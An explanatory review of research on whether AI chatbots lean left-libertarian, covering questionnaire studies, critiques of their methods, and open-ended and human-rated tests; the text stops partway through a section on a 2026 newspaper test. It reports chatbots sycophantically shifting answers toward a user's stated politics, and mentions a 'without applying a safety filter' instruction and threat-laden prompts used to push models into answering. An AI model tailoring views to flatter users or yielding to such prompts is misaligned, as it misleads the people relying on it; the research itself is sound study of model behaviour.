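# Do AI chatbots lean left-libertarian? The evidence and the disputes over measuring it

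## What did the first studies claim, and how did they test it?

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best-known AI chatbot, on 30 November 2022. Within a week, people were giving it political questionnaires of the kind that people fill in online out of curiosity or before an election. Most of the results placed it on the left on economic questions and usually on the side of personal freedom on social ones. A larger study in 2024 reported a similar pattern in chatbots from many companies. Researchers have argued ever since about what causes the pattern and whether a questionnaire made for humans can measure a machine's politics at all.

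The usual name for the pattern, "left-libertarian", can mislead American readers, because in the United States a libertarian wants free markets and a small state. In this literature, "libertarian" describes only views on social questions. A left-libertarian leans left on economics (higher taxes on the rich, more regulation, more public spending) and opposes state or traditional authority over how people live.

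The chatbots in these first studies date from 2022 and 2023, and their makers have since replaced them. The scores are therefore out of date, but researchers still use the methods.

### From base model to chatbot

A chatbot begins as a base model. Developers make one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, to predict what comes next in a huge body of text. The base model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question, it may well produce five more, because many web pages are lists of questions.

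Turning this into an assistant takes fine-tuning, a further round of training on a much narrower set of data. *The political ideology of conversational AI* (Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte, 2023) describes three steps for ChatGPT. First, human trainers wrote good answers to sample requests, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3.5 model to imitate them. Next, several candidate answers were ranked by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model, the reward model, that scores any answer. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot so that its answers earned higher scores. A political lean could come from the text used in the initial training, the trainers' examples or the rankings, and researchers cannot distinguish these sources by giving the finished chatbot a questionnaire.

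### Sixty-two statements, two numbers

Much of this work relies on the Political Compass Test, a free online questionnaire that dates from 2001. The test uses "left" and "right" only for economic positions and measures attitudes to authority on a separate social scale. The Political Compass, the organisation behind the test, says it added the social scale because a single left-right line could not describe parties such as France's National Front, whose economic policies have sometimes been to the left of the French Socialists'.

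The test consists of 62 statements. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), a critique of its use on chatbots, counts 14 on the economy, 18 on personal social values and 12 on wider society, with the rest on religion, sex, and the respondent's country and the world. One reads "the freer the market, the freer the people"; another, "all authority should be questioned". The respondent picks "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Weighted sums of the answers place the respondent on two scales from −10 to +10, one running from left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. The chatbots landed in the libertarian-left corner, which *PRISM* (2024), a paper on auditing chatbots for bias, illustrates with Gandhi. Its examples for the other corners are Stalin (authoritarian left), Churchill (authoritarian right) and Hayek (libertarian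 right).

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) estimated how much weight the website gives each statement by submitting 372 sets of random answers and fitting a formula to the resulting coordinates. On 50 sets held out of the fitting, the formula's typical error was about three thousandths of a point. Only 18 statements affect the economic score, compared with 43 for the social score, so each economic statement counts for more. Changing an answer from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" shifts the economic score by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement, and the social score by an average of 0.47 points for a social one.

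This makes the economic score noisier than the social score. If someone answered at random many times, their economic scores would have a standard deviation of about 2 points and their social scores about 1.2. A single run that puts a chatbot at −2 on economics is therefore weak evidence that it leans left, though repeated runs with similar scores would be stronger evidence.

Researchers know that the test is crude. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it on newer models but acknowledges that fixed choices miss much of what a free answer would contain. The test is attractive because results from different studies can be plotted on the same chart.

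### ChatGPT as a German voter

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte wanted to compare a chatbot's answers with the positions of real parties. They ran three preregistered experiments, filing their plans publicly before collecting the data. Two of the three used voting advice applications, websites that compare a user's answers on policy statements with the positions of political parties. Germany's is the Wahl-O-Mat, which people used more than 21 million times before the 2021 federal election. The parties supply their own positions, so the researchers didn't have to decide what counts as left.

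ChatGPT received the 38 German statements one at a time, with an instruction to reply only "agree", "disagree" or "neutral". It tended to add a justification anyway. It agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with 5 and stayed neutral on 13. The Wahl-O-Mat then returned an agreement score for each party:

| Party | Agreement with ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Greens | 72.4% |
| Socialists (Die Linke) | 67.1% |
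| Social Democrats | 64.5% |
| Liberals | 55.3% |
| Conservatives | 55.3% |
| Nationalists (AfD) | 38.2% |

Such a score can be worked out from the published answers. Each statement earns one point if the two answers match, half a point if only one is neutral, and nothing if they are opposite. ChatGPT and the Greens gave the same answer on 21 statements and opposite answers on 4, and only one of them was neutral on the other 13. That makes 27.5 points out of 38, or 72.4%.

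The four outright disagreements show that ChatGPT was far from reciting a party programme. It opposed a general speed limit on motorways. It favoured abolishing the solidarity surcharge, a supplementary tax, and granting asylum only to the politically persecuted. It also favoured letting companies decide whether staff may work from home. It was neutral on a wealth tax.

Hartmann and colleagues then repeated the German test five times. They ran the same prompts again, reversed the order of the statements, added "please respond" and "thank you", negated each statement, and translated everything into Spanish.

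| Run | Greens | Socialists | Conservatives | Nationalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.4% | 67.1% | 55.3% | 38.2% |
| Identical prompts again | 65.8% | 63.2% | 56.6% | 44.7% |
| Reversed order | 71.1% | 71.1% | 51.3% | 36.8% |
| Polite wording | 78.9% | 73.7% | 48.7% | 31.6% |
| Negated statements | 75.0% | 75.0% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
| Spanish | 71.1% | 71.1% | 56.6% | 39.5% |

The Greens came first in every run, tying with the Socialists in the reversed, negated and Spanish runs, and the Nationalists always came last. A chatbot that agreed with every statement would not have produced this order in the negated run. When the test was repeated with nothing changed (second row), the gap between the Greens and the Nationalists shrank from 34 points to 21. The gap was 47 points with polite wording, but each wording was run only once, and identical runs varied so much that we can't tell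 whether politeness widened it. The results are reliable on the order of the parties, but not on the distances between them.

### The vote shares that were not votes

A weaker step follows. To compare ChatGPT with the German electorate, the three researchers turned agreement scores into something that looks like vote shares, by dividing each party's score by the sum of all six:

share of party *i* = agreement with party *i* ÷ sum of the agreement scores of all six parties

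The six scores add up to 352.8, so the Greens get 72.4 ÷ 352.8, or 20.5%, and the Socialists 19.0%. The Nationalists, the party ChatGPT disagreed with most, still get 38.2 ÷ 352.8, or 10.8%. A human voter with those scores would be unlikely to vote for the Nationalists as often as one time in ten.

The formula makes the parties' shares look similar, because agreement scores never come near zero. Even a respondent who answered "neutral" throughout would score at least 50% with every party. If a respondent agreed equally with all six parties, and so had no lean, the formula would give each party 16.7%. The Socialists won about 5.3% of the votes cast for these six parties, so this respondent would appear to favour them by 11.4 percentage points more than the German public does. Hartmann and colleagues present ChatGPT's figure of 13.7 points as the largest deviation they found, but most of it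 comes from the formula and the party's small size.

The problem is worse for the Liberals. ChatGPT was 3.1 points more favourable to them than German voters were, and the paper uses this as evidence for the libertarian half of its conclusion. But ChatGPT agreed with the Liberals 55.3% of the time, less than its 58.8% average for the six parties. An indifferent respondent would have shown a larger excess, 4.1 points. The Greens' excess of 4.3 points is stronger evidence of a preference, since indifference would account for only about half a point of it.

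Dividing six numbers by the same total doesn't change their order, so the Greens remain the closest party. But the claim about how far ChatGPT stood from the voters no longer holds.

### The Dutch test and the compass

The second experiment used the 30 statements of the Dutch StemWijzer. The Greens led again, matching ChatGPT on 14 statements (47%), only two more than the Socialists and the Social Democrats, who each matched it on 12 (40%). These scores are lower than the German ones mainly because they count only identical answers, with no partial credit for near matches.

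The evidence for a libertarian lean is also weaker in the Dutch results. ChatGPT opposed the legal purchase and sale of soft drugs in coffee shops, and it opposed help with suicide for people who consider their lives complete. Both Dutch liberal parties supported help with suicide in such cases, and one supported the legal purchase and sale of soft drugs. Hartmann and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT was further from the liberals than in Germany. They attributed this to the strength of liberalism in Dutch politics, which they said makes ChatGPT look less liberal by comparison. That may be part of the explanation, but ChatGPT's answers on these two issues were also hardly libertarian.

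In the third experiment ChatGPT took the Political Compass Test, once in the original form and five times with the same variations as before. All six results fell in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. On this test ChatGPT agreed that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime, but it stayed neutral on the controlled sale of cannabis on another questionnaire and opposed the sale of soft drugs on a third. The three questions differ, and a person could hold all three views, but any one answer alone would give the wrong impression of ChatGPT's responses on drug policy.

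This study used 130 different political statements. It used the 38 German statements and the 62 from the Political Compass six times each, and the 30 Dutch statements once. The often-quoted figure of "630 political statements" includes the repeats.

### More questionnaires

David Rozado, a researcher in New Zealand, gave ChatGPT fifteen political questionnaires for *The Political Biases of ChatGPT* (2023). Fourteen classed it as left-leaning, and the other, the Nolan Test, put it in the centre. When Rozado asked ChatGPT directly about its politics, it often replied that it had none.

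The Decoder's news report *ChatGPT has left-wing bias* describes how Rozado's findings changed over successive tests. He first tested ChatGPT on 5 and 6 December 2022 and found it clearly left of centre. About two weeks later he tested it again, saw its answers move towards the middle, and suspected that OpenAI had intervened. He wrote in his newsletter that three of four tests had moved, but in his published paper he put the number at two. He then tested the 9 January 2023 version, which gave the fourteen left-leaning results out of fifteen, and afterwards described the December findings as preliminary.

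It is hard to know whether ChatGPT changed twice in six weeks or hardly changed at all. Rozado typed in the questions by hand, used four tests in December and fifteen in January, and could repeat very little. The January version also refused some questions on a Pew Research Center quiz, so he filled that gap with a result from the December version. The fifteen tests are not independent either, since six come from a single website, IDRlabs, and many such quizzes cover the same topics.

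*Revisiting the political biases of ChatGPT*, a retest published in October 2023, found a milder lean than Rozado had. One coordinates test placed ChatGPT close to the centre, 2.8% to the right and 11.1% towards the liberal end. Another quiz rated it moderately left and very slightly authoritarian. On the Political Compass, it was still plainly left-libertarian, with no softening from the earlier result.

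### Twenty-four chatbots

By the end of 2023, Rozado could automate the testing. For *The political preferences of LLMs* (2024), Rozado gave each of 11 questionnaires to 24 chatbots ten times, for 2,640 completed tests. (LLMs are large language models, the systems behind chatbots.) The sample included OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Twitter's Grok, and openly available models such as Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen.

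Each question went to the model in a fresh conversation, so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. Rozado's script added a randomly chosen opening and closing line that encouraged the model to pick a listed answer. He then used GPT-3.5 to match each reply to one of the options. He checked 119 of these matches himself and agreed with 93%. About 11% of replies contained no usable answer. The figure was 33% for GPT-4, mostly because it responded that it had no political preferences. When a reply was unusable, the script asked again, up to ten times. The scores therefore describe chatbots' answers under some pressure, which is critics' main complaint.

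On the Political Compass, the 24 chatbots averaged −3.69 on the economic axis and −4.19 on the social axis. Chance cannot explain these averages, because Rozado found that random answers landed near the centre, and the average of 240 random runs would stray from its expected value by only about a tenth of a point on the economic axis. Scores typically varied by only about 7% between retakes. Whatever the questionnaires measured was consistent and appeared in products from companies with little else in common.

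Most of the other tests gave similar results. On the American edition of iSideWith, a quiz that matches users to parties, the chatbots' answers matched the Democrats and the Greens significantly more than the Republicans or the Libertarian Party. The lower match with the Libertarian Party doesn't contradict the label "left-libertarian", which has little to do with American libertarianism. On the World's Smallest Political Quiz, which scores support for economic and personal freedom separately from 0 to 100, the chatbots averaged 33 for economic freedom and 71 for personal freedom.

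The Nolan Test results fit less well. The test again placed most chatbots in the centre, with no significant lean on economics and only a borderline one on personal freedom. It has the same two axes as the World's Smallest Political Quiz, so a different theory of politics is unlikely to explain why the results differ. The wording of the questions might explain it, but Rozado had no explanation and called for more work on the validity of the tests.

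In 2024, the evidence that chatbots lean left was already broader than the evidence that they lean libertarian. On the Political Spectrum Quiz, they leaned clearly left but showed no significant lean on the axis from authoritarian to libertarian. They were clearly liberal on the quiz's separate axis for culture-war issues. Someone can be relaxed about how people live and still want an active state, so a test that combines the two attitudes into one social score hides the difference.

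### Before and after fine-tuning

Rozado also gave the questionnaires to five base models, which had not been fine-tuned, from the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families. Their scores were close to the political centre. These scores alone are not enough to conclude that internet text is politically balanced and that fine-tuning causes the lean.

Rozado declined to draw that conclusion, and the data support his caution. About 42% of the base models' replies contained no usable answer. GPT-3.5 was also much less reliable at matching these replies to the test options. Rozado's own reading agreed with its matching in only 56% of a sample of 110 replies, compared with 93% for the chatbots. The scores were mostly indistinguishable from those produced by picking answers at random. A score near zero can reflect centrist answers, but it can also result from random left-wing and right-wing answers that cancel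 out. Rozado called the result suggestive but inconclusive. The base model might already have a lean that shows up only once fine-tuning has taught it to answer questions.

His last experiment was more decisive, though about a narrower point. He fine-tuned GPT-3.5 into three models with chosen political positions. He trained LeftWingGPT on text from publications such as *The Atlantic* and *The New Yorker* and writers such as Joseph Stiglitz, and RightWingGPT on text from *National Review*, *The American Conservative*, Roger Scruton and Thomas Sowell. For DepolarizingGPT, he used material from a think tank that tries to combine the two sides. GPT-3.5 generated additional training answers for each model. The left and right models needed only about 7 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of one), a tiny fraction of a base model's training data.

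As Rozado intended, RightWingGPT moved to the right on the questionnaires, LeftWingGPT moved to the left, and DepolarizingGPT ended up near the middle. One person with a modest budget could therefore override whatever lean GPT-3.5 had started with. This shows that fine-tuning can determine a chatbot's answers to political questionnaires, but not whether it did so in the commercial products.

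## Do questionnaires measure anything stable in a chatbot?

Most early studies made chatbots pick an answer and tried only a few ways of asking. If the scores reflect the chatbot rather than the prompt, they should stay the same when someone rewords the instruction, reorders the answers or claims to be a different kind of person. Stability is a matter of degree, since a chatbot could stay on the left while its exact position shifts. Even a steady position might predict nothing about how the chatbot behaves outside the test.

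### ChatGPT and its own impression of a Democrat

In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) tried to address both the chance variation between runs and doubts about the Political Compass Test itself. For each of the 62 statements, they collected three answers from the model: its own, the one an average Democrat would give, and the one an average Republican would give. They reasoned that the model leans towards the Democrats if its default answers resemble those it gives as a Democrat. The main analysis therefore didn't need the website's scoring, only statements on which answers depend on politics.

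They ran the questionnaire 100 times, shuffling the statements each time, and coded the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). After averaging the 100 answers to each statement, they fitted a straight line across the 62 averages:

default answer to statement *i* = *a* + *b* × impersonated answer to statement *i* + error

On standardised answers, *b* is the correlation between the two sets. It is 1 if they rise and fall together perfectly, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The default answers correlated at 0.96 with the average Democrat's. Their correlation with the average Republican's was −0.12, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the two sets were unrelated rather than opposed. The default answers were opposed to a "radical Republican's", with a correlation of −0.86. In versions for Brazil and Britain, they correlated at 0.97 with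 those of a supporter of Lula, the left-wing Brazilian president, and at 0.98 with those of a Labour supporter.

As a placebo test, the three researchers had ChatGPT write 62 politically neutral statements. Its default answers on these matched both parties equally well, as they expected.

The answers varied a lot between rounds, which the averages don't show. Over the 100 rounds, answers to the same statement in the same role commonly ranged from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Some rounds even fell on the opposite side of a compass axis from the rest.

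### What the critics found

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor criticized the paper in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, a 2023 post on the blog AI Snake Oil. They pointed out that the researchers had tested an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rather than ChatGPT. A University of East Anglia press release gives the version as 3.5, but that name covers a family of models, so the release doesn't identify which one was tested.

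Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the original paper's prompt left no room to decline. When they asked ChatGPT directly for its opinion on the 62 statements, GPT-4 refused on 52 (84%) and GPT-3.5 on 33 (53%). These refusals include replies that set out several viewpoints, or reported what economists think, without taking a side. When they made the chatbot choose from a list, both versions gave a direct answer about 80% of the time. The original paper's prompt went further and demanded a fixed four-part entry for every statement, and the model never refused. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that OpenAI trained its models to follow such formatting requests closely because other software depends on the format.

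The test also compares the model's answers with its own impersonations of a Democrat and a Republican, which nobody checked against real voters. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, Stuart Armstrong of the company Aligned AI noted that a chatbot that is bad at playing a role would look biased on this test even if it were unbiased. One result in the paper suggests this problem. When the model played a member of the military, its answers were closer to its Democrat than to its Republican, although American soldiers and veterans lean Republican. Motoki and colleagues took this as further evidence of bias, but it is equally a reason to distrust the impersonations on which the main result depends.

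The most damaging objection came from Colin Fraser, who reran the prompt on ChatGPT itself. He got the same Democratic lean, so the choice of model may not have mattered much. But the lean appeared only when the prompt named the Democrat first. When the Republican came first, ChatGPT's answers mostly matched the Republican's. Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs* quotes Fraser's estimate that ChatGPT agreed with whichever party came first 81% of the time.

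The layout of the prompt may explain this. Each entry asked for the model's own choice, then the Democrat's, then the Republican's, and the model filled them in from left to right. The answer for the party named first therefore came immediately after the model's own answer, which would have been easy to repeat. Order also affects chatbots more generally. Columbia Business School describes research by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which models consistently favoured the first option in a list. Motoki and colleagues shuffled the statements but not the parties. Their placebo test can't rule out copying, because neutral statements give no basis for different party answers even without copying.

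So the correlation of 0.96 is poor evidence of a lean. This does not refute the results of Hartmann and colleagues or of Rozado, because their main tests never asked the model to speak for a party.

### A second attempt, with real Americans

The closest thing to a reply is *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025), by the same three researchers, one of whom now publishes under another surname. They replaced the invented voters with answers from a 2021 survey by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They asked GPT-4 to answer 19 of the survey's questions as an average American, and repeated this 200 times. The running averages stabilised after about 100 rounds.

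They then compared GPT-4's "average American" with real left-wing Americans, defined as people who felt warmly about Joe Biden and coldly about Donald Trump. The slope of the fitted line was 0.75, compared with 0.45 for actual average Americans, so GPT-4's version followed the left more closely than the real one does. This answers the complaint about the yardstick, but the evidence is weak. With 19 questions, the first slope has a standard error of 0.16, and the gap between the two slopes is only about 1.7 standard errors if we treat them as independent. The test also measures how well GPT-4 portrays an average American, rather than how it answers when it has no role to play.

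### From forced choice to free text

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* examined the constraints of the usual method one at a time. It identified 12 earlier papers that gave chatbots the Political Compass Test, 10 of which used forced choice, a prompt that makes the model pick one of the listed answers. The paper tested ten models with the randomness switched off.

The researchers first listed the four options without insisting on a choice. Four of the models, including three of the four GPT versions, never picked one, and the fourth GPT version picked one only once. The most compliant model, an early version of Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, still did not pick an option on about a quarter of the statements. The researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. The model stressed in 95 of them that it could not hold an opinion. It argued both sides in 63, argued one side in 22,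 and refused to answer in only 6.

Next they added pressure in four steps. The mildest prompt told the model to answer only with the label. The strongest added that otherwise the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. Each family of models reacted differently:

| Models | Response to forced choice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (two versions) | Almost never picked an option, whatever the pressure |
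| GPT-3.5 (two versions) | Picked an option at least 81% of the time |
| Llama 2 (three sizes) | Complied with plain instructions, stopped when threats appeared |
| Mistral 7B (earlier version) | Always picked an option |

GPT-4's resistance is odd, because Narayanan and Kapoor got direct answers from it about 80% of the time with a multiple-choice prompt a few months earlier. Either the model had changed or the difference in wording mattered a great deal. Either way, a compass score for "GPT-4" depends on details that many papers left out.

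For the third step, the researchers kept the pressure constant and varied only the opening question, for example by asking for the model's "view" instead of its "opinion". They used the two models that had answered most reliably. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on economics and −1.9 on the social axis when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state your opinion". Mistral moved from (−3.6, −5.2) to (−6.0, −3.5). Both shifts are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements. For example, it agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

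Despite these shifts, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under all ten wordings. Changing just two economic answers from one extreme to the other is enough to move the score by more than GPT-3.5's 1.7 points.

Finally, the researchers removed the options and asked for free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. They still told the model to take a clear stance, so the test only partly resembled ordinary use. On 19 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format and mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model moved from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

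On economics, about two thirds of these changes were towards the right. On social questions, 85% of GPT-3.5's changes and 69% of Mistral's were in the libertarian direction. The researchers describe this as a shift towards right-leaning libertarian answers, but the same pattern might appear if the models simply disagreed more often. Agreement counts as authoritarian on most of the social statements, so a model that rejects more of them will look more libertarian regardless of what they say. On economics, a model that had agreed with left-wing statements will look more right-wing if it starts rejecting them.

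### Who does the model think is asking?

All these experiments varied the question, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, varied the person asking it. They collected 30,990 responses from six models much newer than those in the founding studies: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a shorter Pew quiz and 1,540 items from Pew surveys. For the survey items, they knew how real Democrats and Republicans had answered.

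To decide which party a model is closer to, they used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much of one distribution of answers one would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Take an invented item with four options. The model always picks option 3. Among Democrats, 10% pick option 1, 20% option 2, 50% option 3 and 20% option 4. Among Republicans the figures are 40%, 40%, 15% and 5%. The calculation starts from cumulative shares, the proportion of answers up to and including each option:

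| | Option 1 | Options 1–2 | Options 1–3 | Options 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Democrats | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Republicans | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1 |

The gaps between the model and the Democrats are 0.10, 0.30, 0.20 and 0, which add up to 0.60. Dividing by 3, the number of steps from the first option to the last, gives a distance of 0.20. The Republican gaps add up to 1.25, for a distance of 0.42. The item therefore counts as closer to Democrats, just as it would if the distances were 0.20 and 0.21. This means the share of such items shows how consistently a model is closer to one party's voters, not how far it is from the other's.

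By default, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. On the 500 survey items that divide the parties most, they were closer to Democrats on 70–77%. When Törnberg and Schimmel put the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before the question, the share fell to 14–43%. All the models except GPT-4o also crossed to the right on the Political Compass Test. The same sentence with "progressive Democrat" raised the default share only to 85–93%.

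Törnberg and Schimmel interpret this as sycophancy, a model's tendency to adapt its answers to what it takes the user to think or want. They think the usual test prompt already implies that the questioner is probably an academic auditor, and that the models give the left-leaning answers they expect such a person to want. They have some direct evidence. The models were asked which answer the questioner wanted to hear on the 30 most divisive items, with no hint about who the questioner was. They named the Democrats' preferred option 75% of the time and the Republicans' 11%. In 94% of the models' descriptions of the likely questioner, the person was a researcher, pollster or similar figure. Telling the models outright that the questioner was an academic auditor changed the results by no more than five percentage points.

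The sycophancy is real, but there are two problems with using it to explain the default lean. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed the assumed questioner at 3.9, close to the midpoint, and sycophancy toward a neutral questioner should produce little leftward lean. The models also gave their own answer and the answer they thought the questioner wanted in the same reply, so the 75% figure may reflect models attributing their own answers to the questioner.

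The most telling result comes from a small follow-up on the same 30 items, in which Törnberg and Schimmel introduced the questioner as a student doing civics homework, an ordinary American answering a survey or a retiree with a survey from the mail. The average distance from Democrats changed by between −0.01 and +0.04. Introducing the questioner as a conservative Republican had changed it by 0.47. If the lean were mainly an adjustment to academic questioners, it should have shrunk a good deal for the retiree.

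Törnberg and Schimmel also argue that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative (a correlation of 0.80), which they call the mark of accommodation. But they tested only six models, and the size of a move depends arithmetically on where it starts. The same problem affects their finding that the models shifted eight times as far for the conservative as for the progressive, because a model that already sides with Democrats on three quarters of items has little room to move further left. A model could also take "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and they accept that this probably accounts for some of the effect.

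They have shown that a default score describes the answers a chatbot gives to someone who reveals nothing political. A user who announces their politics may get very different answers. They do not claim that the lean would vanish under a neutral prompt, and they doubt that anyone could define one.

Scores can drift over time too. Kulp (2025) describes an MIT project that put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost daily during the 2024 US campaign. The traits the models associated with each candidate shifted over those months.

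### Three hundred ways to ask

If every prompt shifts the score, one remedy is to average the results from many prompts. *Navigating the digital spectrum*, from September 2026, did this with eight openly available models, four from Google's Gemma 3 family and four from Alibaba's Qwen 3. For each model, the researchers drew 300 combinations of language (14 in total), instructions, answer labels, answer order and other features. For each combination, they also reversed the labels and the answer order, so that a preference for "A" or for the first option would cancel out.

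The direction of the lean persisted. Most of the models averaged left-libertarian, and the lean was clear in the larger ones. About 70% of the largest Gemma model's answers to economic questions were on the left, and a similar share of its answers to social questions were libertarian. Random answers would give 50% on each. The smallest Gemma model scored 50% on both, so its score near the centre of the compass, like those of Rozado's base models, is no sign of moderation. When told to be a centrist, the largest Gemma model picked "strongly" far less often, but most of its answers stayed on the same side.

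One limit of the design is that no model could decline to answer, because the researchers read off the probabilities each model assigned to the four answer labels. Averaging over 300 prompts deals with prompt sensitivity, the tendency of answers to change with wording, order or format when the question stays the same, but not with this forced choice.

The exact position was much less stable. Changing the language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, though it rarely changed the broader pattern. Some instructions shifted scores more. One told the models to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". This moved social scores 0.6 to 3.1 points towards the authoritarian end in a version of the test where models first wrote a free answer. It also raised agreement with a statement about racial superiority by more than one step on the four-step scale.

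Writing before choosing an answer also seems to affect the result. On 12 matched English prompts per model, Qwen models that first reasoned at length landed 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than when they chose directly. In earlier tests, GPT-3.5 and Mistral shifted to the right on economics when they wrote freely. The Qwen figures are rough because there were so few prompts, but free text evidently does not shift every model in the same direction.

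It is harder to say whether a compass position predicts behaviour. The researchers gave the models political roles and then had them judge whether English texts were hate speech. These roles could move a model almost from one end of the compass to the other. One Gemma model scored −7.4 on economics as a Marxist and +6.9 as a believer in free markets. In the hate-speech task, the choice of political role, its wording and the surrounding context each moved the average probability of a "hateful" verdict by only 0.02 to 0.14, and instructions with no political content had effects of a similar size. A model's compass score can therefore change greatly while its judgements on a politically sensitive task change little. However, the experiment compared assigned roles, and most people don't use chatbots to classify texts, so it remains unclear whether a default score of −4 rather than −1 affects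 the answers users get.

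## Does the lean appear when people use chatbots in ordinary ways?

People ask chatbots to explain a policy or draft a letter, and the chatbots answer in prose. Few people ask them to pick "agree" or "disagree". The free-text experiment in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* came closer to ordinary use, but its prompts still required the models to take a clear stance.

In an open-ended test, the model writes freely and the text is scored afterwards. This requires researchers to make choices that are harder to see in a ready-made questionnaire. They have to pick the questions, and a request for policy advice may produce politically different answers than a request to explain a dispute. They also have to choose whether a person or another language model scores the answers, and what reference point to measure lean against. An American study might use whatever Americans perceive as neutral,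 while a Swedish one can use the positions of eight parliamentary parties. Rozado used another reference point in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025), comparing chatbots' wording with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

### Policy advice for Europe

In *An Analysis of AI Political Preferences from a European Perspective*, Rozado accepted the complaint that his earlier tests had forced models to choose from fixed answers, and noted that much of the research dealt with American issues. He asked 24 models for long, open-ended answers about European politics. Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations for the EU on each of 20 topics, 14,400 in all, and Rozado then repeated the exercise for the UK. He used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify the political leaning of each text.

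More than 80% of the chatbots' recommendations leaned left for both the EU and the UK. On housing, their most frequent terms included "social housing" and "rent control", whereas RightWingGPT, a model Rozado had trained himself, wrote about developers and supply. "Nuclear energy" was not among the chatbots' common terms on energy.

The request itself may account for some of this. A reader commenting on the article pointed out that people on the left write more documents telling governments what to do, so a prompt for recommendations calls up left-wing text. Rozado's other experiments are less open to that objection, because they asked only for information or commentary. GPT-4o-mini scored the tone of the replies from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive):

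| Subject | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| National leaders, 2000–2022 | +0.48 | +0.36 |
| Political parties | +0.71 | +0.15 |
| Mainstream ideologies | +0.79 | +0.24 |
| Political extremes | +0.06 | −0.77 |

The gap for leaders is small and varies by country. The gap for parties is nearly five times as large, perhaps because Rozado included the six biggest parties in each country. In Germany that includes the AfD, and the models wrote harshly about the far right. Leaders who won national office come mostly from mainstream parties. Tone is also an awkward measure of bias, since an accurate account of one party may contain more bad news than an accurate account of another.

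### Ten thousand Americans as judges

A language model that scores other language models may share their lean. Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford had people do the scoring instead. They asked 24 models from eight companies 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). More than 10,000 Americans then compared pairs of anonymous answers, making 180,126 evaluations according to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025).

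On 18 of the 30 questions, the raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The Democrats' ratings are more persuasive because Democrats had little reason to imagine a bias in their own favour. OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, four times that of Google's, and Elon Musk's xAI had the second strongest. The average ratings of Google's and DeepSeek's models across all raters were statistically indistinguishable from neutral, which is hard to reconcile with the results by party.

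In one answer that raters saw as left-leaning, an Alibaba model argued for abolishing the death penalty because human life is always valuable, without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, the answers included more arguments from both sides and more words such as "complex" and "balance". Raters found these answers less slanted and higher in quality. The Polarization Research Lab reports that the instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans.

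The three researchers repeated the exercise with models available by late summer 2025. Hall reports in *AI's Political Architecture* that Americans again rated every major model except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Grok now the furthest left. Democrats saw a left slant in three of the five models. Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers that looked unslanted.

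This method measures how an answer looks to Americans at a particular time. Hall accepts that an answer can look neutral and be wrong, or look biased and be correct. The questions were mostly about values, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### The Washington Post's thirty words

In June 2026 the *Washington Post* put these questions to newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). Each model had to answer in no more than 30 words, at a ninth-grade reading level. A reporter marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both.

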